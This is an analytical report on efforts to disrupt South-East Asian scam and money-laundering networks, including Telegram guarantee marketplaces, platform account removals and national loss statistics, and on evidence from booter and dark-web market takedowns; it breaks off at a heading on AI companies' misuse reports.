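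Lower dollar totals in these markets would not prove that launderers were doing less business, because sellers can also deal privately with regular customers. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, another tracing firm, that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. A Chainalysis analyst described the networks as growing exponentially.

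### Why Huione fell and Xinbi did not

The obvious difference is that FinCEN's finding, an American banking measure, covered Huione and not Xinbi, but Huione's customers did not act as if they feared it. They moved to Tudou, a market Huione part-owned, and kept their money in Huione Pay wallets because Tudou had none of its own. Huione Pay's intake rose by half and then settled about 10 per cent above its old level. TRM's dates are consistent with the finding having had an effect. It says Huione Guarantee announced on 11 May that it was closing its escrow service, ten days after the finding and two days before the Telegram ban, though Robinson puts the announcement after the ban.

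The finding may have mattered more for its effect on Telegram, which had hosted these markets since 2019 and acted within two weeks of the finding. CryptoSlate credits researchers who had traced billions of dollars in sales to scams, so the finding may not have been the only reason Telegram acted.

Chinese police pressure better explains the end of Tudou. Robinson attributes the closure to it, and Tudou closed in the same month that Chen Zhi was arrested and removed to China. Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, followed in April. A government can find the owners of a marketplace run by a known Cambodian conglomerate. TRM thinks Xinbi is probably based in the Golden Triangle, where Myanmar, Thailand and Laos meet. No arrests of its operators had been reported.

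User trust helps explain how quickly each market collapsed or recovered. A launderer with $70,000 on deposit is in effect lending to the marketplace, and may lose both the money and customers when its channels vanish. Xinbi's sellers could find it again under its old name. Huione tried to move its users to another app, ChatMe, but few followed. When it returned to Telegram on 25 May, it had a new username, kept its most valued sellers in private rooms and sent the rest to Tudou. Those sellers went, which suggests that they still trusted the people behind Huione.

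Telegram's change of policy explains how Xinbi could grow freely. When asked why it had left Xinbi's new channels up, Telegram said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they let Chinese users get around their government's limits on moving money abroad. But Tudou closed despite the same tolerance, so the policy can't explain why the two markets fared differently.

Pressure on identifiable owners is the explanation that best fits the sequence of events. The American finding damaged Huione's reputation, its owners moved the business to Tudou, and Tudou closed once China had the Prince Group's chairman in custody. However, Xinbi's growth doesn't show what would have happened to Huione without the finding. Huione was several times larger, and Xinbi grew partly because Huione's customers moved to it.

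### Action against the suppliers

In June 2026 the United States acted against the companies and equipment that the marketplaces used. The US Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group* that it had seized a cloud computing account running the back-end systems of several Huione subsidiaries, including Huione Guarantee. The department did not name the cloud company, though it thanked Google's cybercrime investigators, Elliptic and Chainalysis for information. The seizure came more than a year after Huione Guarantee had supposedly shut down.

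On the same day, FinCEN proposed extending the Huione rule to H-Pay Service PLC, which it had concluded was part of Huione Group, and to any later successor. It allowed 30 days for comments. Covering successors means FinCEN doesn't have to start again each time Huione changes its name. But banks still have to recognise the successor, and the October rule had been in force for eight months before FinCEN named H-Pay.

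Xinbi had prepared for a second ban. From about June 2025, it encouraged users to move to SafeW, an encrypted messaging app from a Singapore company, and XinbiPay, a wallet app made by Anwen Technology in Cambodia. Few moved until January 2026, when Tudou's closure and Chen Zhi's arrest prompted more users to switch. OFAC sanctioned Xinbi and both app developers on 9 September. SafeW Technology is more exposed to sanctions than Xinbi because, as a company registered in Singapore, it needs a bank.

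The Justice Department also obtained a warrant to seize Xinbi's Telegram channels, and the main channel disappeared. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that about 4,600 sellers had been active on the market the week before. Researchers had been asking Telegram to remove Xinbi since the previous year.

Tether can freeze any address that holds its coin, which no one can do with bitcoin. The Secret Service, with Tether's cooperation, froze 52 wallets holding $52.8 million, including two with $12 million that Xinbi used to collect payments from sellers. Xinbi takes in $35 million a day, so the total frozen equals about a day and a half of its inflow. Elliptic argues that the fear of further freezes does more damage than the loss itself. This is plausible because Xinbi's main product is a safe place to leave a deposit.

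As with Chen's bitcoin, the government must win a forfeiture case before frozen USDT can reach victims. In June 2025 the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia filed its *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025), asking a court for 225,364,961 USDT that investigators had frozen and traced to more than 430 suspected victims.

TRM says closing a marketplace also helps investigators, who can follow a launderer's payments to an identifiable endpoint once the pooled wallets are gone. This is a selling point for TRM's software, but it also follows from how the wallets work.

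Criminals can respond by using a different coin. Huione had already created its own stablecoin, USDH, which FinCEN had flagged as hard for police to freeze, according to crypto.news. After the September freeze, Xinbi's administrators condemned Tether's "arbitrary freezing of addresses" and told users that the market would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Switching is inconvenient because Chinese-language dealers already trade in USDT, but users would not need to change networks. USDD also runs on TRON, the blockchain that hosts most of this trade and received 99.9 per cent of the deposits CertiK traced.

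Elliptic said within a day of the seizures that Xinbi appeared to be offline. Robinson expects its operators to try to relaunch, though he thinks the sanctions will make that very hard. He had warned earlier in 2026 that dozens of similar marketplaces were ready to take Xinbi's customers.

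## Company removal counts and victims' reported losses

Scam groups also use the services of a few American companies for much of their contact with victims. They reach people on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, get satellite internet in their compounds from SpaceX's Starlink, and host fake trading sites with cloud firms. These companies publish counts of what they removed, and police and consumer agencies in the victims' countries publish how much people reported losing.

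### Accounts that Meta removed

Meta's counts have grown quickly. Meta and Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts in a March 2026 operation, compared with 59,000 accounts, pages and groups that Meta removed in a December 2025 operation (Axios, *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts*, 2026). Meta reported a count of more than 1.4 million for its joint operation with the Scam Center Strike Force in May (*Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces*, 2026). In September it acted against 3.7 million accounts with help from Singapore's police (Digital Journal, *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help*, 2026). Three weeks later it announced more than 3.7 million removals in an operation against West African networks (NigerianEye, *Meta removes 3.7m accounts in crackdown on West African scam networks*, 2026). The September and October totals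 may overlap, so adding them could count some accounts twice.

The sixtyfold rise in removals over ten months doesn't mean that scammers lost sixty times as much, because the number of partners also grew, and more partners bring more leads. By October, 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries were taking part, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). Meta also counts accounts, pages and groups together, although one worker may run dozens of each.

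Joint operations account for a small share of removals. The Record reports that Meta took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. At that rate, the 1.4 million from May equal about seven weeks of ordinary removals. WhatsApp closed another 6.8 million in the first half of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). Both figures are small next to the 1.1 billion fake accounts that Meta's *Scam Protection Center* lists for Facebook alone in the last quarter of 2025. Meta decides which fake accounts belong to a scam centre, so its count can rise just because its investigators attribute more accounts to scam centres.

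A rough calculation suggests that many scammers came back after their accounts were closed, though none of these totals measures how many. The UN Human Rights Office estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations. At that minimum, Meta closed about 36 Facebook and Instagram accounts per worker in 2025, or one every ten days. Software probably registered many of the accounts in bulk, and some may never have contacted anybody. Even so, an industry that loses accounts at that rate and keeps operating must be replacing them cheaply. Meta could measure the return rate by sampling closed accounts and checking how many of the same devices or payment cards reappeared within a month.

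Meta also has a financial reason to move slowly. It projected in internal documents that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, roughly $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to a Reuters investigation cited by The Record. Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025.

According to the IRS, private companies froze $3.8 million in cryptocurrency as part of the same May operation. In 2025, Americans reported losing more than that to cryptocurrency investment fraud every five hours, on average.

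### Starlink terminals and Funnull

In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Images had shown nearly 80 dishes on one roof, so 2,500 kits would equip about thirty such buildings. In its June 2026 announcement, Meta referred to "thousands" of disconnected kits, apparently a running total that may include the 2,500.

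A satellite operator knows where its dishes are and can switch them off from abroad, even in territory held by a militia. But people near a compound may depend on the same service, so switching off every dish in an area could disconnect them too.

Compounds can also buy new dishes. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) noted compounds across the region switching to Starlink, as Myawaddy's did. Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*, describes smugglers hiding satellite equipment for scam operations among legitimate cargo in the seas between Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. Counting disabled kits without counting replacements can't show how long a compound stayed offline.

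Funnull, the Philippine firm that the United States sanctioned in May 2025, bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to people running fake investment sites. The Treasury linked it to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI, and to more than $200 million in American losses. The average loss was over $150,000 per victim, or about 1,300 victims in total. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to this kind of fraud in 2024, so investigators had probably matched only a small share of the losses to particular sites.

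Sanctions on Funnull don't stop another reseller from buying the same addresses. A year after the sanctions, the companies in the May operation were still shutting down servers and hosting equipment linked to scam networks in South-East Asia. The obvious test of the sanctions would be how many of Funnull's former customers found a new host, but nobody has published that count.

### What victims lose

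UNODC (2024) estimated that scams cost victims in East and South-East Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion, but that range also covers Australia and New Zealand.

Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) described this as losses "at least tripling". The upper figure tripled and the lower one rose almost fivefold, but the two ranges also allow for an increase as small as 2.4 times, from $37 billion to $88.3 billion.

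Adding Australia and New Zealand explains little of the increase. Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion in 2025, about US$1.4 billion. Even if their real losses were five times that and New Zealand's were a fifth of Australia's, the two countries would account for about $8 billion, less than a tenth of the new lower figure. Without them, the estimate would still be more than double the old upper figure.

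Changes in method probably explain more of the rise. The rest could come from larger losses, fuller data from some governments, or a different allowance for victims who never report, and the published ranges don't show how much each contributed. Fortune (2026) describes the 2025 figure as losses caused by criminal groups based in South-East Asia, while Koroleva describes it as losses from scams across the region, whoever ran them.

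National figures rose much less, or fell.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC estimate, wider region in 2025 | $18–37 billion | None | $88.3–114.1 billion |
| US, cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI | $3.96 billion | $5.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| US estimate of losses to South-East Asian operations | About $6 billion | At least $10 billion | None |
| Australia, reported scam losses | A$2.7 billion | A$2.03 billion | A$2.18 billion |
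| Singapore, reported scam losses, first half of year | S$309 million | S$522 million | S$500 million |

None of the national series tripled. Losses may have grown far faster in larger economies such as China and Japan, but if they didn't, much of the increase in the UN figure comes from how UNODC estimated losses.

The US Treasury cites a government estimate that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than the year before, which implies about $6 billion in 2023. It does not name the report behind the estimate or explain the method. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 46 per cent in 2024 and by 24 per cent in 2025. Growth slowed in 2025, but much of that year had passed before the sanctions on Prince Group, the KK Park raid and the main phase of Cambodia's crackdown.

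All the reported loss figures are too low. Some victims feel ashamed or don't know whom to tell, as the Stimson Center's *Countering Digital Deception* (2025) points out. Others don't yet know they are victims, as was true of most people the FBI warned in Operation Level Up. Changes in the rate of under-reporting also distort the trend. For example, a publicity campaign or an easier online form can raise reported losses in a year when real losses fell.

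### Singapore

Singapore has put duties on almost every type of company between a scammer and a victim. Banks work with the police in an anti-scam centre, and mobile operators have limited customers to ten postpaid SIM cards since February 2026. The government has ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. Since April 2026, the government has been able to stop people on a restricted list from opening new cryptocurrency accounts.

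The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports losses of S$913.1 million for the year, down 17.9 per cent from 2024. Its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that losses fell by another 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, and cases by 14.4 per cent.

Cases that began with a phone call fell by almost half, from 3,206 to 1,631, and cases that began on social media fell from 5,883 to 4,488. These two declines add up to more than the total fall in cases, so cases that began in other ways rose slightly. The police count by platform is more informative than Meta's removal totals because it covers scams that got through, including those by people who had opened new accounts.

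Cases on Facebook fell by 36 per cent. On TikTok, which is not among the companies that received the impersonation orders, they fell by 16 per cent. The difference suggests that the orders helped, but cases on Instagram, which Meta also owns, fell by only 10 per cent. Cases on the shopping site Carousell rose by 227, or 17 per cent. Scams involving Pokémon cards rose by 326 cases across all platforms, which could account for Carousell's whole increase, so that increase is weak evidence of displacement from other platforms.

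The evidence of displacement is clearer after Singapore's September 2025 order to Meta, which covered the impersonation of listed senior officials. Scams using those officials' names on Facebook became less common, but scammers began to impersonate people not on the list, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second order in January 2026 added the remaining office holders and other people at high risk, and required Meta to use facial recognition. Meta faces a fine of up to S$1 million if it fails to comply, and the government has proposed raising the maximum to S$10 million.

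Loss figures are less reliable than case counts because police revise them upwards. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) gave losses of S$456.4 million for the first half of that year. A year later, the police put losses for the same six months at S$500.2 million and used that figure to calculate the fall in 2026. The 2026 figure has not yet been revised. Comparing the first published figures for each year gives a different result.

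| Losses, first half of year (S$ million) | 2025, first published | 2025, revised | 2026, first published | Official change | Change between first figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 456.4 | 500.2 | 410.6 | −18% | −10% |
| Investment scams | 145.4 | 178.9 | 169.8 | −5% | +17% |
| Impersonation of officials | 126.5 | 132.9 | 90.8 | −32% | −28% |
| Job scams | 59.0 | 64.0 | 34.9 | −45% | −41% |
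| Phishing | 30.4 | 30.0 | 9.6 | −68% | −68% |

Investment scams, the compounds' main business, may therefore have cost Singaporeans more in 2026. These frauds can run for months and some victims report late, so the police will probably revise the 2026 figure upwards too. The size of the revision is hard to predict. The police reclassified cases from the first half of 2024, which raised the total for that period from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025).

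Phishing losses fell sharply, which makes sense because banks can make it harder for a thief to use a stolen password. Banks have a much harder time stopping customers who have been persuaded to send the money themselves, and such transfers made up 81 per cent of cases. Fewer people fell for investment scams, but the average loss per case rose to about S$75,000.

Singapore's police also froze S$97.7 million of scam proceeds in the first half of 2026, equal to almost a quarter of reported losses, up from an eighth a year earlier. In one trial, police gave banks details of scam-linked accounts, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported, so victims' reports alone had exposed at most half of the accounts in that network.

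### Australia

Australian losses peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022 and fell to A$2.03 billion in 2024, before rising in 2025. The Scams Prevention Framework, which sets duties for banks, telecoms and digital platforms, can't explain the fall because Parliament didn't pass it until February 2025. In March 2026 the government had still not named the sectors it would apply to. The Financial Rights Legal Centre, which represents consumers, described the law as "gathering dust".

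Other measures came earlier. A telecoms industry code has required operators to block scam calls since 2020, and it later added scam texts. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings banks, telecoms and platforms together to share intelligence, opened in July 2023. Reported losses had already started to fall that year, so the Centre can't explain the whole decline.

Text messages provide the best evidence. Australians reported 77,365 scam texts in 2024 and 29,058 in 2025, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Operators blocked 413.9 million scam texts in 2024 and 153.5 million in 2025. Both fell by about 62 per cent, which suggests that scammers were sending fewer texts. If better filtering were the only reason for fewer reports, blocked texts should have risen. A fall in a company's removal count can therefore be good news, even though some companies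 advertise rising counts.

Scammers had other ways to reach people. In 2025, reports of losses that began with online contact rose 32 per cent, and the money lost that way rose 21 per cent.

The rise in Australia's total may partly reflect changes in reporting. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) shows that losses to investment scams and romance scams each fell by 11 per cent. Losses in the "other" category rose by A$290 million, nearly twice the whole national increase. About half of that category comes from a financial-sector exchange that during 2025 stopped telling the Centre which member banks its data covered. If the data came to cover more banks, reported losses would rise even if fraud did not. The corporate regulator's figures rose by 44 per cent, partly because it had simplified its reporting form.

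The Centre combines five sources and subtracts A$438 million for losses reported more than once. In its previous edition, it miscounted reports because a spreadsheet had run out of rows. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) still measures a 29.7 per cent fall in reported losses from the peak, far more than these problems are likely to explain.

### Britain, South Korea, Taiwan and China

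British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into a bank transfer since October 2024, normally up to £85,000. Losses to this kind of fraud were £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, 12 per cent more than in the same period of 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Reimbursement moves the loss from the customer to the bank and leaves the scammer with the money. It should reduce fraud only as banks block more transfers to limit their own losses, and the first half of 2025 was early to expect that.

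South Korea's losses to voice phishing, in which callers pose as prosecutors or bank staff, passed 1 trillion won for the first time in 2025. The government announced tougher duties for banks and telecoms that August, too late to change the year's total much.

Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that imposes duties on financial firms, telecoms and advertising platforms. China's equivalent has been in force since December 2022. Any fall in Chinese losses since then could be due to the law, the arrests in Kokang or scam operators targeting more foreigners.

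### Whether scammers turned to other countries

Losses fell in Singapore and Australia after companies there did more to stop scams, while American losses kept rising. Scammers may have shifted to American targets, since a worker who writes English can message someone in Ohio as easily as someone in Perth, but Singapore's decline is too small to explain much of the American increase. Singapore's losses fell by about US$155 million in 2025, while reported American losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by US$1.4 billion. Even if scammers had replaced all the money they lost in Singapore with money from Americans, that would account for only a ninth of the rise. American losses were also growing fast before Singapore's began to fall.

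Recruitment hints at where the operators are heading. Koroleva reports that advertisements linked to the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish and Norwegian, as well as English. UNODC takes this as a sign that the groups want workers from Europe and North America. Such workers could also defraud people in their own languages. But a growing business would look for new victims in Europe even if people in Asia had become no harder to cheat.

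A better test would compare two countries that share a language and platforms, only one of which had imposed a new rule, and follow reported cases in both for a year or two. It would need agreed definitions, which don't exist. Singapore, for example, counts cryptocurrency losses only when coins leave the victim's account or wallet, so it leaves out bank transfers to fake cryptocurrency sites. A single large loss can also distort a country's figures. Losses in Singapore to impersonation on social media rose by 71 per cent in the first half of 2026, but without one victim's loss of S$2.1 million, they would have fallen.

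## Before-and-after studies of takedowns in other online criminal markets

Researchers have come close to running that kind of test on denial-of-service attacks, with Britain and the United States as the two countries. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell them, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of the targets are people playing online games. Police have been arresting booter operators and closing their sites for about a decade, and researchers can count the attacks every week. Good records also exist for drug markets on the dark web, because researchers can copy the listings and sellers' names.

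### Measuring a takedown

An interrupted time series uses the trend before an event to predict what would have happened without it, then compares the prediction with what happened. Suppose attacks are growing by two a week and reach 100 in the week before police seize several sites.

| Week after the seizures | Predicted attacks | Observed attacks | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 62 | 40 |
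| 2 | 104 | 74 | 30 |
| 3 | 106 | 86 | 20 |
| 4 | 108 | 98 | 10 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The seizures prevented 100 attacks, about a week's worth. On a graph, that is the area between the predicted and observed lines. Comparing the four weeks with the average for the three weeks before the seizures, 98 attacks a week, would ignore the growth and give only 72 attacks prevented. If attacks later rise above the prediction, the extra ones reduce the total.

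The calculation can't separate the effect of the police action from the effects of anything else that happened in the same weeks, such as a school holiday. Researchers can build seasonal patterns into the prediction, or compare the results with those from a country that the police action did not reach.

### Booter closures from 2016 to 2018

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks using honeypots, decoy machines that resemble the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy records the victim's address. The study also collected the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. The two counts matched only moderately well, but they fell sharply at the same times.

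The model covered June 2016 to April 2019 and allowed for growth and the time of year. Attacks fell significantly below its prediction on five occasions. The table's last column multiplies the size of each fall by its length to give the total shortfall, measured in normal weeks of attacks.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
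| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

In the case that prevented the most attacks, HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. The closure followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent, and police seized nothing. Customers then had more trouble finding and comparing booters.

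Webstresser was the largest booter of its day, and police arrested its alleged administrators in four countries, but the booter market recovered within weeks. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market.

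Collier and colleagues doubt that sentencing has a consistent effect, and think other events may have contributed to the fall in October 2018. Some of the links they drew could also be coincidental, because they found the drops in the data first and then matched them to news events, with about a dozen police actions and court dates to choose from. Honeypots also miss some attack techniques. From March 2019, booters' own attack totals kept growing while the honeypot counts levelled off, probably because booters had switched to attacks from networks of hijacked machines.

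### Adverts shown only in Britain

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Only people in Britain who searched for terms related to booters, the services that sell these attacks, saw the adverts. The researchers indexed attacks on Britain and the United States to 100 in June 2016 and compared the slopes of the two trend lines. In 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to -0.1. Attacks on Britain started growing again a few months after the adverts stopped.

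The American comparison makes this the best-designed evidence in either Cambridge study. The comparison assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country, which fits a market built around gaming. A British teenager was sentenced over vDOS in the month the adverts began, which could also explain the result, but in the model the sentencing reduced British attacks for only three weeks. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed, short-term results, so the British success may be hard to repeat.

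### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI, working with the NCA and Dutch police, seized 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. American and British police arrested seven people. The NCA also set up fake booters that let customers register and then showed them a warning. In May 2023 American authorities seized 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures.

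Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared four sets of attack records in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the researchers had helped police pick the targets, so they had a reason to hope for a large effect.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
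| Netscout, a security company, for the type of attack booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The last column gives their model coefficients as percentages. They summarise the drop as 20 to 40 per cent, but the honeypot estimates are very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range for Hopscotch of 3 to 62 per cent. Police time seizures for Christmas because they expect more attacks during the holidays. But two of the four sources also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so some of the 2022 drop was probably seasonal.

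The drop lasted at most six weeks. The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any of the four sources. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned. Operators also got faster at setting up replacement sites, with the median time after buying a new domain falling from 8 hours to 2, and fewer of them relied on American domain companies.

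The booters that returned at new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than their old addresses had, but the number of attacks recovered. New booters may have taken the business, or a small group of committed customers may account for most attacks. Two big booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures.

The fake police sites had about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive within about a week of their peak. Their larger purpose was to make customers suspect that any new booter might belong to the police, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Forum users were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. Some operators left the market, including one who advertised for programming work. But police were still seizing booters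 in April 2026, when The Hacker News (2026) reported the seizure of another 53 domains.

### Drug markets on the dark web

Operation Onymous closed several drug markets in November 2014 and led to 17 arrests. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) compares five markets before and after the operation, three that police closed and two that survived. The operation's effect lasted less than two months, and some dealers moved to the surviving markets.

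Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise. Economists often treat enforcement as a tax, because dealers charge more when they run a greater risk of prison. If prices stay flat while dealers leave, the remaining dealers probably have enough stock and see little extra risk.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* applied an interrupted time series analysis to 39 markets between 2013 and 2015. The number of sellers fell by 627 after the police operation Onymous, and by 910 after Evolution, then the largest market, closed without police involvement. Sellers can use several names, so these figures don't count people. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) used bitcoin payments to follow 31 markets from 2013 to 2019. Of these, 24 closed abruptly because of police raids or fraud by their operators. Total trade fell only temporarily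 each time, as users moved to markets that were still open.

In July 2017, police tried to exploit this habit of moving in Operation Bayonet. The FBI closed AlphaBay, a leading market, without saying so. Many of its users moved to a smaller market called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, turned off the encryption of private messages and collected buyers' street addresses. Then they closed it and announced what they had done.

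*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) traced the histories of 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, a rival of AlphaBay and Hansa, in July and August 2017. Half had sold on AlphaBay, 2 per cent on Hansa and 8 per cent on both. The other 40 per cent had no traceable past. Of the sellers with a traceable past, a third had changed their username, their encryption key or both. A seller who changes his key gives up a way to prove to customers on a new market that he earned good reviews on the old one.

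The study concludes that the police's secret control of Hansa frightened sellers into abandoning their reputations. That is plausible, but Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have turned up on Dream Market in any case. The study also has no figure for how many new sellers lack a history in an ordinary month. It does not measure sales, so it cannot be used to calculate the harm avoided.

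The effect on sellers' habits seems to have worn off. After European police closed the Archetyp market in June 2025, sellers reappeared within hours with proof of their identity, according to GI-TOC's *An archetypal drug market*.

### Ransomware and hosting

Ransomware groups lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit, one of the best-known groups, resurfaced a week after Operation Cronos, an international police action against it. The return of its website shows that the group survived, but not how many victims it went on to attack. Judging the operation would require weekly counts of victims or ransom payments, and a prediction of what those counts would have been without the operation.

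Criminals also rent servers from "bulletproof" hosts, which promise to ignore complaints and resist takedowns. In the TAKEDOWN '26 workshop paper *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) used software to classify 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal Telegram communities. The software labelled about 207,000 as adverts for hosting, mail-sending systems and similar services, and half of them appeared in a single community.

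Closing that community looks like an efficient way to disrupt the trade, and most sellers advertised in only one place. But half of the ten busiest sellers used several communities. The paper does not examine what happened after a closure, and the number of adverts may be a poor measure of sales. When people checked a sample of messages the software had labelled as adverts, about one in five was not an advert.

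### What lasted longest

The British adverts had the longest effect, about seven or eight months. They probably worked by discouraging newcomers, many of whom believed that buying an attack was legal. A warning can correct that belief, but it does less to deter people who already know they are committing a crime.

Closing a place where buyers find sellers had the next-longest effect, at 13 weeks. The effect of mass seizures combined with arrests lasted ten weeks in 2018 and six in 2022. The May 2023 round, which hit mostly the same booters, had no measurable effect. The effect of closing a single site lasted about three weeks. Police usually made arrests on the same day as the seizures, so the separate effect of the arrests is unknown.

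Damaging trust has the most experimental support. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) recruited 392 people online and put them in groups of three sellers and four buyers, who traded for 20 rounds. Sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and buyers could rate them. In some groups, the researchers secretly intercepted a fifth of purchases, so the goods never arrived and buyers did not know why.

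Market efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that people achieved, was 70 per cent lower in those groups. Sellers earned 63 per cent less, and sales were 18 per cent lower. Replacing a fifth of the ratings with random ones had no effect, probably because buyers went back to sellers they already knew. As a side effect, the biggest seller's share rose from 41 to 59 per cent, since a seller with two sales was unlikely to lose both.

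A bank does something similar when it cancels stolen cards just after a criminal has bought them. Unlike buyers in real markets, the experiment's buyers could not switch to another market or claim a refund. On a guarantee marketplace, the seller's deposit can cover a failed purchase, so failed deliveries might not drive buyers away.

### Why markets recover, and whether scam groups do too

The markets that recovered quickly were easy to enter. A booter needs a domain name, some rented servers and a way to announce its new address. Small scam groups like those in Vietnam can start almost as cheaply.

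Rival suppliers also help a market recover. Onymous left two large drug markets open, and customers moved there. Scam groups have a similar choice of marketplaces, as Xinbi's growth after the fall of Huione showed. Closing several suppliers at once leaves customers fewer places to go, but attacks still came back after the 2022 seizures took half the booters offline.

Sellers recover faster when they can take their reputation with them. Scam groups can approach victims from a new account as easily as from an old one, because the victims have never heard of them, but they do need a reputation with money launderers and other suppliers. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of posts on a Russian-language forum where criminals buy software that hides viruses from antivirus programs. It finds that the trade depended on escrow, deposits and trusted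 middlemen, although experienced members thought most of the sellers were cheats or incompetent. Removing the middlemen should therefore disrupt the trade more than closing a seller's account.

Payment companies can also make a market harder to use. Collier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin. Scam groups are less vulnerable to this because they already use cryptocurrency, but their victims still have to buy it somewhere.

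### Where the comparison breaks down

The booter trade was tiny next to the scam industry. vDOS's operators made about $600,000 in two years. Xinbi took in that much every 25 minutes in mid-2026, though most of it was customers' money, not profit. A young man running a booter may quit after a police visit and look for a programming job, but a business earning billions can afford lawyers, new buildings and bribes.

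Booter operators also had nobody to protect them. Police arrested them at home in countries such as the United States, Britain and Israel, and American companies had registered 43 of the 49 domains seized in December 2022. Seizing a scam group's websites leaves its buildings, workers and armed guards in place. Deterring booter users also has no close equivalent in scam compounds, because workers held by force can't decide to stop. Warnings would have to reach people before they accept a fake job or send money.

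Even within the booter market, the effect of enforcement sometimes depended on how far the police could reach. The Webstresser arrests had no significant effect on attacks against Russian targets, and the researchers link this to Russia's approach to extradition. But the December 2018 seizures cut attacks on Russian targets by a third for nine weeks, perhaps because customers there lost their supplier whether or not they feared arrest.

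Scams also take longer than booter attacks. A booter customer who loses a site can launch the same attack from another one the next day, but an interrupted scammer may lose victims for good, so a short interruption could prevent more harm than it does in the booter market. The effect would also be harder to see, because scam victims often report late. Researchers would do better to run an interrupted time series on something that changes quickly, such as the weekly number of scam texts or new fake trading sites, around the date of a raid or a power cut.

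## AI companies' reports and experiments on misuse from abroad

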